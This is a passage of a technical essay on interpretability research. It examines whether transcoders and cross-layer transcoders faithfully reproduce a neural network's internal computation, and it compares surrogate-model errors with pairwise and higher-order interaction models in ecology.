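This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two tables. In the example it is 3·1² + 6·2² = 27. Computing every entry would be extremely expensive for a large network, but there is a cheaper way to estimate the sum. If v is a random direction whose components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then the average of

‖J_MLP·v − J_transcoder·v‖²

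over many choices of v is the same sum. Each sample only requires measuring how the two outputs change when the input moves slightly in the direction v.

In the toy model, the penalty removed the feature for p but left the features for the first three inputs slightly distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary and describes two difficulties. A transcoder could exploit the penalty by learning features with large weights and very high thresholds, which are barely active but strongly affect the Jacobian. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable in real networks. If a network spreads one concept over ten neurons that also serve other concepts, the Jacobian will contain traces of those other concepts, which an analyst may not want the transcoder to reproduce.

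The penalty also covers only tiny changes to training inputs, so a transcoder could match the layer's responses to those changes and still go wrong on a very different input.

### Two steps turned into one

Olah argues that transcoders can't compute things too differently from the network, because each one has to match the network's state after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same contents in memory after every step would probably be the same program. Cross-layer transcoders weaken this constraint. They must still match the output of every MLP, but the features that produce a late output may read from a much earlier state.

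Georg Lange and colleagues demonstrated the consequence in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which the machine-learning conference ICML lists for 2026. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The expression is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

e = r(a − b − 1), f = r(b − a − 1), g = r(c − d − 1), h = r(d − c − 1)

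and the second computes

i = r(e + f + g + h − 1)

When a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and g and h do the same for c and d:

| a and b | c and d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| different | equal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| equal | different | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, trained on all 16 possible inputs with 32 features available in each layer, both reconstructed the network perfectly. In the per-layer version, the second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the network does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer version had no active second-layer features.

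The transcoder instead used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four each responded to one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. The other four each responded when one of the XORs was false, and cancelled the corresponding intermediate values. An analyst would conclude that the network goes from its inputs to i in a single step and that e, f, g and h play no part in the answer.

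An intervention between the layers shows that this is wrong. Setting e, f, g and h to 0 when the expression is true lowers the network's i from 1 to 0. The transcoder predicts no change because none of its active features read those values. Comparing Jacobians would also reveal the problem, but only if they are taken with respect to the second layer's own input. When the expression is true, the derivative of i with respect to each of the four intermediate values is 1 in the network and 0 in the transcoder.

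### Why the shortcut is cheap

The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used for feature i is

S = tanh(c·‖Dᵢ‖·aᵢ)

where c is a constant and Dᵢ joins together all the directions in which the feature writes, one for each layer. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of 16 layers, the length of Dᵢ is √16, or 4. Sixteen separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 16. The tanh function makes the difference even larger, because it levels off at 1. A strongly active feature therefore costs about 1 however many layers it writes to. Some transcoders have no penalty and simply keep a fixed number of the strongest features, in which case the extra directions are free.

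In the XOR network, three neurons are active when the expression is true, for example e, g and i. A single feature in the lookup table can replace all three. The table needs a different feature for each combination, but the penalty applies only to features that are active at the time. The shortcut therefore has a lower training loss, as long as there are enough features to cover the combinations.

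That condition may not hold in a real language model, which has far too many possible inputs to list. Lange and colleagues accept that their network is tiny and that lookup tables might be impractical for larger ones.

Merging layers is also sometimes correct. Several layers may add to the same feature without using one another's output, and so act like one large layer. To distinguish this from a real sequence of steps, the researchers suggest blocking the information that passes from one layer to the next. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce each other, and break down if the later layer transforms the earlier one's result.

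### Signs of shortcuts in language models

The researchers looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained both kinds of transcoder with 10,000 features per layer, and fitted all the per-layer transcoders jointly to keep the comparison fair. In the cross-layer version, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while in the per-layer version the number was similar across layers. This difference could arise because early features in the cross-layer version compute what the model itself computes in later layers, or because many features really do persist from early layers.

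They then used existing transcoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B to draw attribution graphs for several dozen prompts. In the cross-layer graphs, nearly all of the contribution to the output came from the first two layers, whereas in the per-layer graphs the contribution built up steadily with depth. Different groups had trained the two sets of transcoders, so how they were trained may explain part of the difference.

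The most detailed example is the MIT software licence, which Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it predicts "sell" with a probability close to 1. The per-layer graph contains one group of features for words such as "sell" and "sale" and another for present-tense verbs in general, which suggests that Gemma combines ordinary grammar with memory. The cross-layer graph has no equivalent of the verb features and leads almost directly from the words of the licence to the answer, which suggests pure memorisation.

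The verb features seem to represent something real. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers reversed them at modest strength, Gemma wrote "selling" instead of "sell", and the same intervention changed the verbs in an invented licence. This shows that the features can influence the form of a verb, but not that Gemma relies on them to recite the MIT licence, because changing features artificially can have an effect that the network doesn't normally use. Without knowing the true mechanism, the researchers could not rule out that the cross-layer account was right and the per-layer transcoders had added steps that Gemma doesn't take.

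Evidence from other networks is mixed. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and kept the 360 strongest features per token across all layers. Layer 3 received an average of 13.8 features although its output is easy to reconstruct, while the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues also attribute the early surplus to early features being able to write to later layers with little penalty. But layer 16 received the most features, 14.4, so the transcoder had not moved most of the computation into the first few layers.

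Ameisen and colleagues' disturbance tests don't clearly favour per-layer or cross-layer transcoders. The two matched the direction of the network's response about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had a smaller error one layer after the disturbance, but their errors grew slightly faster in later layers.

The usual scores for attribution graphs can't settle the matter, because shorter paths raise them. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from known sources rather than reconstruction errors. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the cross-layer and per-layer graphs had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). If 80% of the influence survives each step, 64% survives two steps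 and 41% survives four. A graph that skips steps therefore gets a higher replacement score even if it explains each remaining step no better.

Matching a model's outputs doesn't show that a transcoder computes them the same way. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that per-layer and cross-layer transcoders behaved very similarly when they replaced the MLPs of an image model. The paper continued with the cross-layer kind because it shows contributions between layers, which is useful only if those contributions also occur in the original model.

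### Whether an unfaithful account has to make wrong predictions

A commenter on the XOR study argued that faithfulness is about how a surrogate behaves out of distribution. The commenter suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1 to see whether the cross-layer transcoder's answers differed from the network's. Lange replied that this was worth trying but that faithfulness requires more than generalisation. Two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, so testing their answers would not distinguish them. The commenter didn't dispute the definition, but cared about unfaithfulness only when it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on new inputs.

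The XOR network itself supports Lange's point. Consider a one-step formula with a term for each true combination:

i = r(a − b + c − d − 3) + r(a − b + d − c − 3) + r(b − a + c − d − 3) + r(b − a + d − c − 3)

The formula gives the same i as the two-step network for every input between −1 and 1, including fractions. To see why, let u be the distance between a and b, and w the distance between c and d. Neither can exceed 2, so the formula and the network both simplify to r(u + w − 3). The formula would therefore pass the commenter's test on that range, although it leaves out a step. The trained transcoder may have had different weights, so it could still have failed the test.

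As with rival circuits, the missing step matters if someone plans to edit it, because the formula implies that editing e or g will do nothing. The commenter's standard would cover this case if "new inputs" included internal states set by hand.

Lange and colleagues also mention checking whether a model calculates the intermediate steps of a mathematics problem or has memorised the result. A transcoder that tends to replace calculations with lookup tables is a poor tool for this check, even if it predicts every answer in the test.

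### How much of a real layer transcoders recover

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested transcoders on a network whose true features are known. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.01, but its features' output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465.

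In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoder features with the neurons of ordinary language models. Across 13 published transcoders, they found many features that closely matched a single neuron in both what they read and what they wrote. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, these accounted for 9% of the features but 64% of all activations.

In this layer, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron-like features alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining features reached about 0.05. Some shortfall is unavoidable, since a few dozen active features can't reproduce every response of a layer with thousands of neurons. But in late layers, the MLP's own most active neurons matched its Jacobian at least as well as the whole transcoder did, with no additional training.

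The other features also depended heavily on the random starting weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in those weights. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and roughly half of those were neuron-like. With one of their two training methods, many of the remaining features had barely moved from their random starting directions.

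Those features can still be useful, though it is a mistake to treat every readable one as a step in the network's computation. Transcoders were much better than single neurons at representing specific two-word phrases, and in a case study of the word "red", some features combined several ambiguous neurons into a clearer concept.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also did a preliminary analysis of two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They see this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The evidence is weak, because a feature that several layers really build together would not resemble a single neuron either.

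### Attempts at more faithful replacements

Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, so that writing to 16 layers incurs the same penalty as 16 features. They had not tested this. Another commenter had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers. Lange and colleagues also propose letting features write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer network, a limit of five layers would reduce the connections between layers from 3,240 to about 400, so training would take much less compute. Shortcuts within the five layers would still be possible.

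Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, changed the building blocks instead. An active transcoder feature can write in only one direction at each layer. They replaced features with small linear maps, each of which switches on for certain inputs and then transforms the whole internal state:

ŷ = Σ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ)·UₜVₜx

Here φ determines how strongly map t is active, and the matrices Uₜ and Vₜ define the map. One active map can respond to changes in many directions, so a few maps can match much more of a layer's Jacobian than the same number of features. In the 18-layer research network, the maps matched the Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with equally many active parts. As the researchers increased the size of the surrogate, the maps' match also stayed more stable, while that of the transcoders seemed to get worse. The drawback is that it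 is harder to say what a map does than which direction a feature writes in.

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) describes a closely related design that shares parameters between the maps so that each can act on every direction of its input. The design achieved a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, but that result concerns its outputs and does not show whether it computes them the way the original layer does.

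Shabalin and Piotrowski trained an ordinary transcoder but initialized each feature to read the same direction as one of the MLP's neurons, with a little noise added. After training, 92% of the features read a direction fairly close to a neuron's, compared with 11% after random initialization, and training reached the same loss sooner. Features often stay near their starting directions, so the higher figure partly reflects the initialization.

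*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) checks for a different kind of unfaithfulness, in which later layers of a surrogate correct the mistakes of earlier ones. The adapters are transcoders that help a base model imitate a version trained to reason. The researchers put adapter layers into the reasoning model a few at a time. Its predictions always changed less than when adapters approximated every layer, and the change shrank steadily as more original layers remained. If the later adapters had worked only by correcting earlier ones, mixing them with original layers should have caused larger errors.

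## Where the comparison with ecology holds and where it fails

A pairwise model of a community, a copy of a network with most of its dimensions removed, and a transcoder are very different, but they go wrong in similar ways. Each belongs to a restricted class of models, and researchers fit or check it on restricted data. If the system contains something that the class leaves out or the fitting procedure penalises, the model substitutes something else that works equally well on those data. The error appears when someone pushes the system into a state the data did not cover.

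Pérez-Reche gives a definition that covers all these cases. A complicated model M* is reducible to a class of simpler models if the class contains a model M for which

d( Φ(M), Φ(M*) ) ≤ ε

Here Φ is whatever the simpler model has to reproduce, d measures the discrepancy, and ε is the accepted tolerance. If Φ is the abundances along the cycle of System 2, the published pairwise fit satisfies the condition for a fairly small ε. If Φ is the growth rates at every combination of abundances and ε is zero, no pairwise model of the same three species satisfies it, because a linear function can't equal one that contains a product. A surrogate with high fidelity satisfies the condition when Φ is the network's outputs on a dataset. In both fields, people go wrong when they assume that a model that satisfies the condition for an easy Φ would also satisfy it for a harder one.

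For an ecologist, the harder Φ is the correct coefficients, while for someone studying a neural network it may be the network's internal steps.

### Perfect surrogates without the steps

The true and fitted ecological models describe the same species, so each coefficient in one has a counterpart in the other. Better data can therefore correct errors in the fitted coefficients. If an ecologist could measure growth rates at every combination of abundances within some range, a Lotka-Volterra model that matched every measurement would also have the right interactions, because polynomials that agree throughout such a range have the same coefficients.

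Perfect agreement is not enough for a network. Consider one that computes

y = r(x) − r(−x)

where r again replaces negative values with zero. Engineers call this function ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". When x is positive, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0. When x is negative, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, which the network subtracts. Either way, y = x.

The linear surrogate y = x therefore has an R squared of 1 on any dataset. It has no missing terms and is correct for every input, however unusual. But the network computes y with two nonlinear units, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Setting the first unit to zero makes the output 0 for every positive x but leaves it correct for every negative x. The formula y = x doesn't predict this, because it would also fit a network with a single connection of weight 1, where cutting the connection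 would change the output for both positive and negative inputs.

The surrogate's only variables are x and y, so strictly speaking it is not wrong about the units. The analyst makes the mistake of assuming that a linear formula must come from a linear computation.

Parity can lead to the opposite mistake. The parity of several on/off inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are on, and 0 otherwise. If we write +1 for off and −1 for on, the product of all the inputs is −1 when the parity is 1, and +1 when it is 0. When the inputs are independent and equally likely to be on or off, this product is uncorrelated with any product of fewer inputs. With four inputs, the best additive, pairwise or three-way surrogate is therefore a constant, with an R squared of 0, while a fourth-order surrogate can fit perfectly.

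An analyst might conclude that the network combines all four inputs in one step, but it could also work in pairs. The XOR of a and b is r(a + b) − 2·r(a + b − 1), so a network can compute the XOR of x1 and x2, the XOR of x3 and x4, and then the XOR of the two results. Another network can add the four inputs to get a total S and compute

r(S) − 2·r(S − 1) + 2·r(S − 2) − 2·r(S − 3)

As S goes from 0 to 4, this gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Both networks are right on all 16 inputs, and the same fourth-order formula describes them. In the first network, setting the XOR of x1 and x2 to zero makes the output the parity of x3 and x4. The second network has no unit that holds this intermediate result, so it has no corresponding unit to set to zero.

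The order of a surrogate describes the network's function, not how many values the network combines at each step. A wiring diagram doesn't determine the order either. The blogger manlius argues in *Higher-order links and broken standards* that a graph shows which elements can influence which, while "pairwise" restricts the rule by which they do so. Every connection in a circuit diagram joins two units, but a unit such as r(x2 + x3 − 1) depends on its two inputs jointly.

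### Shared resources and hidden units

Ecological models can also leave out variables. Species often compete by eating the same food, which appears nowhere in a Lotka-Volterra model. Pérez-Reche shows that removing the food from the equations creates three-way terms among the species. With a single resource of amount R, the full equations are

dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ·(cᵢR − mᵢ)

τ·dR/dt = s − δR − R·Σ cⱼNⱼ

Species i consumes the resource at a rate cᵢ and dies at a rate mᵢ. The resource has a supply s and decays at a rate δ, and τ is small if the resource adjusts quickly. Each term involves at most two of the changing quantities.

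If the resource adjusts much faster than the species, it stays close to the level at which supply equals loss:

R = s / (δ + Σ cⱼNⱼ)

Substituting this into the first equation removes R. When the species consume the resource much more slowly than it decays, the formula is approximately

R ≈ (s/δ)·(1 − u + u²), with u = Σ cⱼNⱼ/δ

The term −u makes the species compete in pairs. The term u² contains products such as N2·N3, which are three-way terms in the growth of species 1.

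For example, suppose there are three species, and s, δ and every c equal 1. The growth rate of species 1 is then 1/(1 + N1 + N2 + N3) − m1. When species 1 is rare and the others are absent, adding 0.1 of either species 2 or species 3 lowers this rate by 0.091. Adding 0.1 of each lowers it by 0.167, less than the 0.182 sum of the separate effects, because one competitor cannot eat food that the other has already eaten. An ecologist who recorded only the species would need a three-way term to describe this, but pairwise terms would be enough if the ecologist also recorded the food.

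Such terms are common. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* finds that they generically arise in models that include resources explicitly. Letten and Stouffer (2018), in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of higher-order interactions*, simulated several consumer-resource models and fitted species-only models with and without higher-order terms. The fits without them did as well in only one case, in which two consumers competed for two essential resources that grew logistically, and each consumer's uptake was proportional to the amount available. Letten and Stouffer count any non-additive effect of density as "higher-order", even between two species, so their definition is broader than one that requires three. Calleja-Solanas and colleagues excluded the two-species kind from their simulations.

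Eliminating the resource gives simple equations only if the resource adjusts quickly. Otherwise, its level depends on the species' past abundances, and the equations for the species alone need a memory term. Mustri, Duan and Pawar (2025), in *Accuracy of the Lotka-Volterra model fails in strongly coupled microbial consumer-resource systems*, tested a pairwise model without this term. They calculated its coefficients directly from the equations of simulated microbial communities, so the errors came from the pairwise form, not estimation. The errors grew when species released more of what they consumed as by-products that others could eat, especially if the species also had similar diets.

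Each approximation had the same equilibrium as the original community, so comparing only the equilibria would not have revealed how differently the two responded to small disturbances. The approximations generally returned to equilibrium more slowly. In every original community, some small disturbances grew before they died away, but in more than half of the approximations, all small disturbances shrank from the start.

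The hidden units of a network play a similar role to the resources. One of the networks that compute x1 + 2·x2·x3 contains the unit r(x2 + x3 − 1), which adds its inputs and applies a threshold. Removing this unit from the description leaves the product x2·x3, just as removing the food leaves N2·N3. In a feed-forward network, each layer depends only on the current input, so the removal is exact and introduces no memory term.

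Analysts can also record hidden units much more easily than ecologists can record resources, because it takes only a few lines of code when the network's weights are available. Mustri and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of pairwise coefficients can reproduce the same equilibrium and similar dynamics, and that measuring the chemicals along with the species would partly solve this problem.

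However, adding variables to a model does not always make it more realistic. Pérez-Reche describes a way to remove any three-way term among spins, each +1 or −1. The method adds a variable with eight states, one for each combination of the three spins, and connects it to each spin separately. Every connection is then pairwise, and the equilibrium statistics of the spins stay exactly the same. But the added variable is only a table of the combinations. A physicist would not find it in the material, whereas an ecologist can measure a resource. The lookup-table features of the cross-layer transcoder for the XOR network were much like the added variable.

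### What an experimenter can do

A field ecologist often has a single time series and no way to restart the community from the same state. The series records abundances, so the ecologist must estimate the growth rates before fitting a model to them. Calleja-Solanas and colleagues also cite evidence that the effects of higher-order interactions become indistinguishable from noise as the number of interacting species increases.

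Someone with a network's weights can rerun the network on the same input, try combinations that never occur in the data, calculate derivatives without estimating them from noisy records, and set any unit to any value. Testing whether two inputs interact at a given baseline takes four runs. Ecologists may be unable to run a test they know they need, whereas a test on a network is usually easy to run once someone thinks of it. Drori's pruned circuits with the wrong pronoun rule failed on sentences about two people of the same gender, which anyone could have written. Researchers can't test every possible input, however, since a text of 100 words has about 10³⁰ masked versions.

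People who can only query a closed model have much less access. They are like an ecologist who can stock a tank with any mixture of species but can't see which species eats which.

In the parity networks of *Same behavior, different mechanism*, longer recordings don't help if several units go unrecorded, because the data depend on those units' reliabilities only through their product. This leaves a third of the integrated information undetermined.

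A lake with one fish species removed is still a possible lake, and its behaviour is of interest in itself. Setting one unit of a network to zero, however, may put the network in a state that no input would ever produce, where its weights may act differently than they do in normal use. Even activations copied from another input may form a combination that is new to the network. So a surrogate that fails to predict the effect of an extreme edit could still describe the network's ordinary computation correctly.

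### Recovering a network from its outputs

Several mathematical results seem to contradict the claim that outputs can't determine a network's steps. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that choosing inputs and observing outputs is often enough to work out how many layers and units a ReLU network has, and all its weights.

Their method relies on the network's function being made of flat pieces. The inputs at which a unit switches on or off form its boundary, and the slope of the output can change there. In a network with two inputs, the boundaries of first-layer units are straight lines. The boundary of a deeper unit bends where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

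The size of the bend gives the weight between the two units. Suppose the first layer computes h1 = r(x1) and h2 = r(x2), and a unit in the next layer computes r(h1 + w·h2 − 1). This unit switches where h1 + w·h2 = 1. When x2 is negative, h2 is 0, so the boundary is the vertical line x1 = 1. When x2 is positive, the boundary is x1 = 1 − w·x2. If w is 0.5, the boundary moves left by 0.5 each time x2 increases by 1, so anyone who finds where the output changes slope can read off the weight.

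Two ambiguities always remain, because the function doesn't change if we reorder the units in a layer, or if we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. To recover everything else, Rolnick and Körding require that neighbouring flat pieces have different slopes and that the boundaries of any two connected units cross. If a unit is never active at the same time as a unit it feeds, for example, a small change in the weight between them doesn't affect the output, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can determine that weight.

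Other theorems fix the architecture, meaning the number of layers and units. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, considered networks whose layers never get wider from input to output and have at least two units each, except for a single-unit output layer. For every such architecture, they constructed a network whose weights, up to the two ambiguities, are shared by every "general" network of that architecture that computes the same function. Almost all networks are general, but the definition excludes special cases, such as networks with two units that compute multiples of each other. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which any two networks with the same layer widths and the same function must have equivalent weights.

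Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, removed the restriction on how the widths change. They proved that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable weights, so these weights remain identifiable after any sufficiently small change. This does not imply that training usually leads to such weights. The same paper describes another open set in which infinitely many weights give the same function, although no unit can be removed. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) also finds that the amount of redundancy depends on the weights.

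The network y = r(x) − r(−x) fails these conditions. Its units switch at x = 0, but the slope of the output is 1 on both sides, so there is no visible boundary. This requires exact cancellation. If the second unit's outgoing weight were −0.999 instead of −1, the slope would change from 0.999 to 1 at x = 0, and a sufficiently precise experiment would detect the boundary. For inputs spread evenly around zero, the R squared of the best linear surrogate would still be within a millionth of 1. The theorems concern exact functions, but an analyst with a surrogate has only an approximation.

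The theorems also require the function's values throughout a continuous region. The two networks that compute x1 + 2·x2·x3 agree on all eight combinations of 0 and 1, but not in between. At x1 = 0 and x2 = x3 = 1/2, the one with a single hidden unit outputs 0 and the other outputs 1. Someone who can enter fractions can therefore distinguish the networks by their outputs alone. A language model normally receives whole words or pieces of words, though someone with access to its interior can also feed it values between those of two words.

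Networks with different architectures can still be twins if the theorems don't cover them. Suppose a recurrent network applies one ReLU layer three times and its feed-forward twin has three copies of that layer. Recovering the weights from the outputs would at best produce three matching sets, which would not show whether one layer runs three times or three layers run once. The recurrent network and the chain in *Same behavior, different mechanism* are further from the theorems' assumptions, because their units are noisy and can only be on or off.

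In practice, the method works only on a small scale. Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. The hidden layers had ten units each, except for the layers whose size they varied. They point out that a network's owner can defeat the method by adding noise to the network's outputs.

Even complete success would give the analyst only the weights, which anyone studying an open model already has. Those weights still need explaining, unlike the coefficients of a Lotka-Volterra model, which explain the system by showing which species eats or harms which. Méloux and colleagues knew every weight of their small XOR network and still found many circuits and algorithms that passed the usual tests.

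### Errors that build up over time

An ecological model starts each prediction from its previous one. If it overestimates a species' growth rate by 0.01 and nothing corrects the error, the predicted abundance will be 2.7 times too high after 100 units of time. Calleja-Solanas and colleagues report some systems in which the pairwise model follows the true community closely for a short period and then diverges. The approximations Mustri and colleagues tested were reliable only when the community settled down within a certain time, and this limit was longer when the resources adjusted faster.

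A surrogate for an image classifier predicts each image separately, so a mistake on one does not affect the next, and an average over many images can hide a few very large errors. Matching a community's long trajectory can be a harder test than matching the same number of separate outputs, because small errors have time to grow. It can also be an easier test if the community returns to its cycle after a disturbance, because that return also reduces some of the model's errors.

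Networks have their own ways of accumulating errors. When transcoders replace several layers at once, each one receives the errors of those before it. A language model also adds each token it produces to its input. If a surrogate matched the model's next token 98% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would reproduce 50 tokens in a row only about 36% of the time. Surrogates that score well on single tokens may therefore do much worse on whole answers.

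### What counts as the true model

Calleja-Solanas and colleagues wrote the equations for their communities themselves, so they knew for certain that species 3 does not eat species 1. Nobody has such equations for a real lake. The researchers note that Lotka-Volterra terms can be seen as the first terms in an approximation to more complicated functions, so even a perfectly fitted coefficient might summarise many processes left out of the model. But ecologists generally agree on the variables, and their difficulty is finding out how the species affect one another.

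A trained network is nearly the reverse case. Anyone with the weights knows the exact rule for every unit, but researchers disagree about which larger variables should describe the network. They may use neurons, directions in the activations, features from a sparse autoencoder or the steps of an algorithm. In the dispute over the clock and the pizza, for example, more measurements of the same networks would not establish either level of detail as the right one.

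This makes some charges of misattribution harder to prove in a network than in a simulated community. If a surrogate wrongly predicts the result of an edit, the error is clear whatever variables people prefer. If it correctly predicts every edit researchers test but describes the computation in unfamiliar terms, critics need a reason to prefer their own description. Researchers can avoid this dispute by building a network by hand, as Lange and colleagues did with their two-step XOR network, because they then know which steps they put in. But hand-built networks, like simulated communities, can't show how common the problem is.
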